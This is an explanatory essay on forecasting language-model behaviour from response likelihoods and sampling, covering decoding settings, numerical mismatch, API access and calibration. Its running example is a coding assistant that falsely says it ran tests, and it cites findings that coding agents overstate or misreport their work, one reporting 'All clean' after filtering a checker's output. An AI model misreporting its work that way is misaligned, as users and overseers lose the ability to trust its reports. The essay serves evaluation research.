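# Predicting a Language Model's Behavior from the Probabilities It Assigns to Its Own Possible Responses

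## What is being predicted, and from what?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and the companies that build them want to know before release how often a new model will do things like lie to a user or help with a crime. Tests answer this only partly, because users put the model in far more situations than any laboratory tries. Chan discusses this gap in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. The usual test is to let the model respond many times and count how often the behavior occurs. An evaluator can instead write down a response, such as a particular lie, and compute how probable it is under the model, without waiting for the model to produce it. How well that number predicts behavior depends first on what it is a probability of, which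 is easy to get wrong.

### The probability of a response

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text by sampling, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is drawn, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. A rollout is one complete response, or one complete run of an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools. Developers often change the probabilities before each draw with decoding settings such as temperature and top-p, but the arithmetic here assumes that they have not.

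Each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so the probability of getting "all" and then "the" is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication, known as the chain rule, works at any length. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position t. The last token is a special marker that ends the response. "No" and "No, sorry" therefore count as different responses, and the probabilities of all complete responses add up to 1.

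The formula applies to any response y, whether or not the model wrote it. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* that people normally sample the response, but they can also fix it in advance and compute its probability. Computing the probability of a fixed text is called scoring, or teacher forcing, and the text is called a candidate response. They scored one set of prompts and responses with 552 models and mapped how the models differ, without using any text that the models had generated.

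Products of many probabilities get very small. Two hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to about $10^{-60}$. Evaluators therefore add logarithms instead:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean a more probable text. ("Likelihood" here always means a computed probability of some text, never a model's statement about what is likely.) Every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to score lower than short ones regardless of content. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalized log-likelihood, $\frac{1}{T}\log p(y \mid x)$. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) uses this version, while *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose training data, divides by the number of characters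 unless it specifies otherwise. Normalizing makes responses of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is no longer the logarithm of how often the model would produce the response.

### A coding assistant that skipped the tests

Suppose a user asked a coding assistant to run the tests after editing a program's parser. The assistant edited the parser but did not run the tests, and the user now asks whether it ran them. The probabilities in this table are invented, and are much larger than a real model would give to most exact sentences, to keep the calculations readable. The token counts treat each word and punctuation mark as one token and leave out the end marker, assuming its probability is close to 1.

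| Candidate response | True? | Probability | Log-likelihood | Tokens | Log-likelihood per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No, I did not run them." | yes | 0.24 | −1.43 | 8 | −0.18 |
| "Yes, all tests pass." | no | 0.19 | −1.66 | 6 | −0.28 |
| "Yes, I ran the test suite and everything passed." | no | 0.17 | −1.77 | 11 | −0.16 |
| "I ran them and they all pass." | no | 0.15 | −1.90 | 8 | −0.24 |
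| "No. I edited the parser but never ran the tests." | yes | 0.05 | −3.00 | 12 | −0.25 |
| Everything else | mixed | 0.20 | | | |

The most likely single response is honest, but the three false ones have a combined probability of 0.51. A user who asked the question many times in the same situation would therefore get a false response at least half the time.

The problem is worse if the evaluator wants one response to represent "what the model would say", because different ways of choosing it can give different responses from the same probabilities. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.40, "No" with 0.33 and "I" with 0.20. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, then starts with "Yes" and can continue to "Yes, all tests pass.", which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.52 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.19. That response is false, even though the most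 likely complete response is true. Ranking by log-likelihood per token puts a different false response first, the one about the test suite.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work in real sessions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of 339 claims, from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded the point, 235 overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken, and 21 misreported the outcome of a check. One agent announced "All clean" after filtering a checking tool's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run, a response that an evaluator would have trouble writing down in advance.

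### What the likelihood of one wording leaves out

What the evaluator of the coding assistant wants to know is how often it gives a false response in any wording. Call the set of all such responses S. The behavior probability is the sum over the set:

$$p(S \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x).$$

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, define their alignment score as a sum of this form over all acceptable responses, averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of just twenty tokens. Huang and colleagues instead sample responses, have a judge (a second language model) decide which ones belong to the set, and use the fraction that do as their estimate. Scoring gives only a lower bound on the behavior probability, which rises as the evaluator thinks of more wordings. In the table,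 the bound is 0.19 after one false response, 0.36 after two and 0.51 after three. If every response not in the table were false too, the behavior probability would be 0.71.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced that term for the way wordings with the same meaning divide probability among themselves. If "computer" and "PC" are equally good answers to a question, each takes probability from the other, so the most likely string may not express the most likely meaning. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this competition cannot change which option ranks first if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. By the same reasoning, the false responses in the table are safely ahead as a group, since they lead the true ones by 0.22 and only 0.20 is unaccounted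 for. An evaluator who had scored only "No, I did not run them." and "Yes, all tests pass." would have found the honest response ahead by 0.05 with 0.57 unaccounted for, which is too much to conclude anything about the behavior.

Experiments on real models show that a single response can reveal little about a model's behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. A request counts toward the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful, so 74% is not the rate at which the model responds harmfully. But for most of the requests, the behavior probability was above zero even though the greedy response was harmless.

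A response's likelihood is also different from the probability that it is correct. The assistant did not run the tests, and the 0.24 on "No, I did not run them." is the probability that it would admit this in those words, not its confidence that the admission is true. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found that across the questions of a benchmark, answers with higher likelihood were often more likely to be correct. But when several responses to the same prompt were compared, as an evaluator does when ranking candidates, likelihood was not a good indicator of which were right.

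Finally, someone could describe the situation to the model and ask, "What would you tell the user?" The model might write, "I would admit that I had not run them." This is a self-prediction, which is text the model generates in response to a different prompt. It has its own likelihood, which the chain rule does not relate to the 0.51.

### Why evaluators want likelihoods anyway

Scoring a response is faster than generating one. Generating 200 tokens takes about 200 sequential runs of the network, because the model needs each token before it can compute probabilities for the next. A candidate response is already complete, so one run covers every position. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scores six candidate responses for each test item and counts the one with the highest length-normalized log-likelihood as the model's choice. This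 takes one run of the network per item and requires no generated text or judge. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has one mode in which a judge grades generated text and three that only compare probabilities: those of the letters labelling two options, of two whole responses, or of two alternative endings to a response that has already begun. Scoring requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose.

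Likelihoods also vary smoothly. A multiple-choice accuracy score changes only when one option overtakes another, but the probability of the correct option can rise long before that. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps developers who use small models to predict how large ones will perform. Replacing the usual scores with likelihood-based ones improved decisions based on small models on 90% of benchmarks, and reduced the error in predicting a large model's score on 73%. This is good evidence that likelihoods are less noisy, but the benchmarks measure knowledge, mathematics and coding, so it is little evidence about whether likelihoods predict lying.

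*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses smoothness in another way, to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct scores, so the measured rate of bad responses depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a likelihood margin, the log-likelihood of a bad response minus that of a good one to the same prompt. This margin is a differentiable function of the model's weights, so Nadaf could calculate how the first step of training on insecure code would shift it, and compare that with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The step without that framing shifted the margin more toward the bad responses. Responses generated by the trained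 models did not show the same ordering, so the margin was either more sensitive than the judge or sensitive to something else.

A margin can favor the honest response even when the model usually gives false ones, as with the coding assistant. Its margin for "Yes, all tests pass." against "No, I did not run them." is −1.66 + 1.43, or −0.23, and a negative margin favors the honest response. Haseeb and Tahir state that their margin "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", and they sample responses separately to measure that.

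The last attraction of scoring is that it can measure the probability of very rare responses. If a behavior occurs once in a million responses, an evaluator who samples a thousand has a 99.9% chance of never seeing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its own large sampling exercise could measure at about one in 200,000 messages. Scoring has no such limit. A candidate response with a log-likelihood of −14 has a probability of a little under one in a million, and computing it takes a single run of the model. But that is the probability of only one wording, and an evaluator can only score wordings that somebody has thought of.

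### Grading a forecast

A forecast of behavior can do well on one measure and badly on another, so it matters which measure a study reports. Correlation across situations shows whether the forecast is higher where the behavior is more common. The error in the predicted rate, often given as a ratio, shows how far the forecast is from the true rate. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of models or prompts that the forecast puts in the right order, with 50% as chance. Heineman and colleagues use a measure of this kind to check whether training datasets rank in the same order with small models as with large ones. If every forecast were exactly ten times too high, ranking accuracy and correlation on a logarithmic scale would both be perfect despite the large error in the rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had unreleased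 OpenAI models respond to real past conversations and used the rate of misbehavior as a forecast. This method uses sampling rather than likelihoods, but the same measures apply. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 or 6.67 cases per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. Yet for one behavior, using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting it as a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the released model produced 35.2. A forecast should also be compared with a baseline. Chan suggests chance, or a group of forecasters who know only basic facts about the model, and would keep forecasters from running the test before they commit to a prediction. For one release, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model,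 and their forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories.

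## When does a likelihood equal a sampling frequency?

In one case, a likelihood is an exact forecast. Suppose software generates responses by drawing every token from the same probabilities that the evaluator uses for scoring. By the chain rule, the chance of drawing all the tokens of a response y is p(y | x). As the number of independent rollouts N grows, the share of them that match y settles at that value:

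$$\frac{\text{number of rollouts equal to } y}{N} \longrightarrow p(y \mid x).$$

If a response has probability $p$, its frequency in $N$ rollouts typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The coding assistant's response "No, I did not run them." had a probability of 0.24, so it would appear about 240 times in 1,000 rollouts, give or take 14.

This holds for any model, however badly trained, because it follows from how sampling works. But scoring and sampling must use the same weights (the numbers the network learned in training), the same context (all the text before the response) and the same numerical engine (the software and hardware that do the arithmetic). The temperature must be 1, and no setting such as top-p may remove tokens. y must be a particular sequence of tokens, since several sequences can spell the same text.

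Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) checked something close to this in *D-Models and E-Models*, using eight models at temperature 1. They asked each model for a list of hundreds of numbers drawn from a stated distribution, such as 70% twos and 10% each of ones, threes and fours. They then compared the probability the model gave each number, averaged over the list, with how often that number appeared. The average difference was 0.04 or less for every model, and chance alone would produce a difference of 0.01 to 0.03 in lists of a few hundred numbers. In the 70% task, the frequencies in the lists differed from the requested ones by about 0.1 per number, so the token probabilities were much closer to what the models wrote than the requested distribution was.

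### Temperature and top-p

Before it has probabilities, the network computes a score $z_i$ for each token i, called a logit. Temperature T divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, which can also be written in terms of the probabilities $p_i$ at temperature 1:

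$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose two options have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.988 and 0.012. An evaluator who scored the second option at temperature 1 would overestimate its frequency by a factor of about eight. If the model were sampled at temperature 2, the probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the evaluator would underestimate it. Temperature affects rare tokens most. If one token has nearly all the probability and another has one in a thousand, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the second to about one in a million.

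Top-p removes tokens entirely. The software keeps the smallest set K of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen value, and rescales them:

$$p_K(i) = \begin{cases} p_i \,/ \sum_{j \in K} p_j & \text{if } i \in K, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At top-p 0.9, the first option reaches the threshold alone, so the second is removed. At 0.95, both remain with their probabilities unchanged. A response that contains even one removed token can never occur, whatever its likelihood at temperature 1. Even a mild setting can remove tokens. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026) that OpenAI's interface used to reject any top-p other than 0.98 for its GPT-5 models. With that setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 can never appear if another token has 0.985.

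An evaluator who has the full set of token probabilities can correct for both settings by adjusting the probabilities at every position and then multiplying. The likelihood of the whole response is not enough to make this correction. Suppose the coding assistant starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" it has two equally likely continuations, both false, and after "No" it has only one, which is true.

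| Response | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5, each token | Temperature 0.5, whole responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First false response | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| Second false response | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| True response | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.471 |
| Both false responses | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.529 |

Real software does what the third column shows. "Yes" rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.692, and the tie after it stays a tie. The last column squares the three complete likelihoods and divides by their sum, 0.34. So lowering the temperature makes false responses more common, while an evaluator who adjusted the complete likelihoods would predict that they become rarer. The difference comes from the rescaling. Applied to each token, temperature divides by a sum that depends on the tokens so far:

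$$p_T(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T_y} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/T}},$$

where $T_y$ is the number of tokens and v runs over the vocabulary. Applied to whole responses, it divides all of them by the same constant.

Software also differs in whether it reports probabilities from before or after these adjustments. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) gives this as one reason that reported probabilities fail to match sampling, and proposes that the software report the distribution it sampled from.

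### One text, several token sequences

A model might write "unsafe" as a single token, or as "un" followed by "safe". The reader sees the same word, but the two sequences have separate probabilities. The probability of a text s is the sum over every token sequence τ that spells it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{\tau \text{ spells } s} p(\tau \mid x).$$

An evaluator who scores a text usually runs it through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and scores the one standard sequence it returns. The probability of that sequence is a lower bound on how often the text appears. If a word has a probability of 0.020 as a single token and 0.001 as two tokens, scoring gives 0.020, while the word's frequency in rollouts approaches 0.021. A long response has too many possible splits to add up, since even a six-letter word has 32 if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. Models mostly learn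 from text in its standard split, so the missing probability is usually small for ordinary prose.

The same problem can appear when an evaluator scores a model's own rollouts. If the evaluator saves only the text, the tokenizer may later split it differently than the model did. Li and colleagues avoid this by passing on the token IDs, so the scored sequence is identical to the sampled one. This does not help with candidate responses written by a person.

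### The context

The x in p(y | x) includes more than the user's question. A deployed chatbot's context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, and a chat template adds markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The context may also include earlier messages and tool descriptions. If an evaluator leaves these out, the likelihood can be correct for the context they tested but not for any context that users encounter.

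*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes how the probabilities a model should assign depend on the form of the prompt. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, a model that continues ordinary text about the coin should write "heads" about as often as such texts do. A model that has to predict the next toss gets the most predictions right by always answering "heads", so its ideal probability for "heads" is 1. Both probabilities are correct for their prompts, but an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

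The context of a deployed model can also change without warning. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X used a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Likelihoods computed with the old prompt would not have applied to those users. If a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning trace also becomes part of the context.

### Different arithmetic and different weights

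Two computers can produce different probabilities from the same weights, tokens and context. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. That order depends on the software, the chip and the other requests the chip is processing.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by having models answer the same questions 50 times while the chip handled various other questions. They recorded the ten highest token probabilities at each position. About 90% of these varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than these overall figures suggest, because most of the recorded probabilities were close to zero and could vary only slightly.

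For rare responses, the logits are more informative. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely. If a rare token's logit rises by 0.1 and the others don't change, its probability rises by about 10%, whether it started at one in a hundred or one in a million. That change is tiny in percentage points, but it raises the token's log-likelihood by about 0.1 in both cases.

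The largest differences appear between separate programs. Companies often train models by reinforcement learning, in which one program generates responses and another scores them and updates the weights. The method assumes that both programs compute the same probabilities. To test this, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, loaded identical weights into a training program and into vLLM, a widely used program for generating text, and compared the log-probabilities of up to 256 likely tokens at each of 6,000 positions. In an ordinary (dense) model, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.079, a factor of 1.08 in probability, and the largest was 1.00, a factor of 2.7. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, the standard deviation was 0.336 and the largest difference was 10.47,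 a factor of about 35,000. One cause is that the two programs often picked different parts. They picked the same parts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. Even at those positions the standard deviation was 0.240, so there must be other causes.

Most of those 256 tokens would rarely come up in sampling. Li and colleagues, using small dense models, looked at tokens that the generating program had actually drawn and found much smaller differences. With the weights in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the average difference was below 0.001 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). With the 8-bit format FP8, it was about 0.02 nats, or 2%. Over a long response, the 2% differences added up to 8.9 nats, which is a factor of about 7,300 in the likelihood of the complete response. The differences do not cancel out because the other program gives lower probabilities, on average,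 to the tokens that the generating program draws.

Sometimes a single token causes the mismatch between the probabilities that the generating program and the training program give a response. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and sound, describes tokens that had a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and as low as 0.01 in the training program. The probabilities of the other tokens in those responses differed by only about 0.001 between the two programs.

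Setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) does not remove the problem, because a tiny numerical difference can change which token is most likely, and everything after it. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in a test on mathematics problems, over 90% of responses diverged between hardware and software configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% did in the more precise 32-bit format.

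Evaluators who control both programs can remove the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents VeXact, a generating program that uses the same calculations as the training program and fixes the order of operations. The two programs then compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities, with some loss of speed.

This probably matters less for predicting behavior than a factor of 7,300 suggests. Each program's probabilities still add up to 1, so any probability one wording loses goes to other wordings, many of which may show the same behavior. Two greedy responses can also differ in wording but give the same answer. Comparisons between individual responses are easier to change. The coding assistant's likelihood margin was only −0.23, and a difference of 1.00 on one token would be enough to reverse it.

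Differences in the weights can cause much larger gaps. Li and colleagues also kept the generating program's weights fixed while training continued. The gap in log-likelihood for a whole response grew by about 0.7 nats per training step, which means the ratio between the two likelihoods roughly doubled at each step. This rate depends on the training settings, but likelihoods from a nearly finished model may be a poor guide to individual responses from the released one.

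### Who can compute these numbers?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can meet all the conditions, because they can choose the context, software and decoding settings, score any candidate response and read the full reasoning trace. This need not take much computing time. Yu and colleagues' comparison took about eight minutes on four graphics processors.

Candidate responses are harder to score when users can reach a model only through a company's servers. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 working model services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and 164 of them (23%) returned log-probabilities. The models behind those 164 services included xAI's, several of OpenAI's and many with public weights. But the services listed only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position in the text the model generated. If a token from a candidate response is not on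 the list, the evaluator learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. If it is on the list, and the service accepts a partly written response, the evaluator can build up a score by adding one token at a time. This method works worst for unlikely responses, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

Access to log-probabilities has narrowed for newer commercial models. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A later reply in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. In March 2026, OpenAI forum users could still get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 if they switched reasoning off. With reasoning on, one error message read "logprobs are not supported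 with reasoning models".

Users cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, whose settings run from "low" to "max" according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. EvoLink, which resells access to the model, lists log-probabilities, temperature and top-p as removed options. OpenAI says the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra can still run without reasoning, but it may not return log-probabilities even then. According to OpenAI's 2025 interface reference, users can receive the reasoning tokens in encrypted form and send them back to the model, but they cannot read or score them.

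Outsiders also cannot keep the weights, or the software and hardware that run them, fixed. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that new serving software made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with unchanged weights (*Changelog*, 2026). Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests. They also checked 189 model services every hour for over four months and detected 37 likely changes to the weights, software or hardware. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, so the copy an evaluator downloads and scores may differ from what a hosting company serves under the same name.

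Outsiders can only sample a closed model's responses, which Wagner and Abend mention as a way to approximate its probabilities. They lose little by this when studying common behaviors, since the rollouts come from the provider's own software and settings, the same ones that customers use. They lose more when a behavior is too rare to show up in the samples.

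## If a model is calibrated, what is it calibrated to?

In most papers that call a model calibrated, the term means that answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Nothing guarantees this, because it depends on the world as well as the model. Forecasting behavior requires calibration to how often the model gives each response. The model has this calibration when scoring and sampling use the same settings, so a response with a probability of 0.8 appears in 80% of rollouts, whether it is true or false.

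Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions, each time giving one answer a probability of 0.99, and that answer is correct on 80% of the questions. An evaluator who predicts that the model will write its favored answer will be right 99% of the time, but a user who takes 0.99 as the chance that the answer is correct will overestimate it by 19 percentage points. Now suppose a second model favors the same answers but gives each a probability of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated to the truth, but an evaluator who predicts its favored answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

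Many behaviors evaluators worry about have no correct answer to compare with. For example, whether a chatbot will help with a crime is a question only about what the chatbot will do.

### Measuring calibration to the truth

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by probability, then compares the average probability in each bin, conf(b), with the share of answers in it that are correct, acc(b):

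$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The model that always gives 0.99 has all its answers in one bin, so its ECE is |0.80 − 0.99|, or 0.19. A low ECE does not mean that a model knows much. One that gives each of four options 0.25 and is right a quarter of the time has an ECE of zero.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the letters that labelled the options. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration usually improved with size and with a few example questions in the prompt. But good calibration required showing the models the options before they chose, because otherwise the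 probability of an answer would be split among its different wordings. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The target was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct, so it depended on both what the model answered and whether those answers were true. If 20 of the 30 were right, the ideal prediction was about 0.67. But a high share does not always show knowledge. They note that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

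In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested GPT-4's calibration after each stage on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The probabilities that the pre-trained model gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were correct. Post-training made the match significantly worse, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.007 to 0.074. Calibration still varies a great deal among post-trained models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

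Later work found larger calibration errors in other post-trained models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o. The ECE was 25.2% on medical questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example responses, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. DPO also produced the worst calibration among the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

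Researchers can often repair this kind of calibration, but the repair can make the probabilities worse at predicting what the model will do. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. That temperature would turn probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into about 0.86 and 0.14, which are better estimates of whether an answer is right. But if the developer still runs the model at temperature 1, it will write its favored answer 99% of the time, and an evaluator who relies on the 0.86 will underestimate how often that happens. The same caution applies to the method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, which cut the two errors to 7.0% and 5.4% by using a pre-trained model as a reference to correct the confidence of a post-trained one.

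### Why a best guess should look overconfident

Wagner and Abend argue that post-training changes the task, so the old standard of calibration no longer applies. Pre-training is a form of distribution estimation, in which the model learns to give each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the data. Training with rewards is closer to response prediction, in which the model should return the single best response. In their example of a biased coin, this means always calling "heads".

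The same thing happens with any uncertain answer. Suppose that one answer is right with probability 0.8 and the only alternative with probability 0.2, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the likelier one. Pre-training minimizes the average log loss,

$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at q = 0.8. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is

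$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,$$

which keeps rising until q = 1.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Average log loss | Sampled answers that are correct | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 68% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 79% | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 80% | 0.20 |

A developer who wants correct answers should therefore prefer the overconfident model. But developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model, which keeps q below 1.

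Wagner and Abend call the usual complaint about overconfidence a "category error", because the probability of writing an answer is not supposed to equal the probability that the answer is correct. They would have the model state in its response how likely something is, which they call second-order prediction. A model whose only goal is accuracy can still state 80%, because that can be the accurate answer to a question about likelihood.

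This argument is about what a model should ideally do, but current models often state probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked models for the probability of a claim and of its negation, which should add up to 1. Even when they averaged five responses for each, GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 10 percentage points for 59% of 100 pairs, and Llama 3's for 94% of 400 pairs.

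A model can also be calibrated to what people say. Wagner and Abend describe a model that, when asked whether the Earth is flat, gives each answer as often as American adults did in a survey. It would say "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" otherwise. Its probabilities would match the population exactly, but one user in ten would get a confident false answer. Wagner and Abend prefer a single response that describes the disagreement and the evidence.

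### Calibration over meanings

If training on log loss produces calibration and training on rewards destroys it, the pattern should also appear when models answer in their own words. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this in over 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" went in the same group. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. This share estimates a behavior probability, where the behavior is giving that answer in any wording. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that among questions where the largest group has 70% of the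 responses, that group's answer is correct 70% of the time.

Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pre-trained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes log loss as pre-training does, were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO.

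Their explanation starts from a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its log loss by moving probability from its favored answers to the others. The saving would be

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that pre-training finds such savings if they are easy to learn, for which they have only partial proofs.

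To make the adjustment while writing one token at a time, the network needs information from the start about which answer it is likely to give. It plausibly has this information when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer takes a long calculation. They tested this with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems, training a small set of extra weights to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The extra weights only had to match what the model would say, whether or not it was correct. Where they matched it closely, the original model was well calibrated. The match was poor when the model reasoned before answering, and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

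When pre-trained models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the responses. This is the reverse of the model that writes the same answer 99% of the time and is right 80% of the time. A user can rely on the most common answer among 50 responses, but the responses vary enough that an evaluator who has seen only one cannot be sure of the next. Post-trained models were also underconfident on these problems when they reasoned, although they were overconfident on harder ones. Wagner and Abend's argument does not by itself explain this underconfidence. A model rewarded for giving its best guess can still make different mistakes in different attempts.

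### Confidence before and after reasoning

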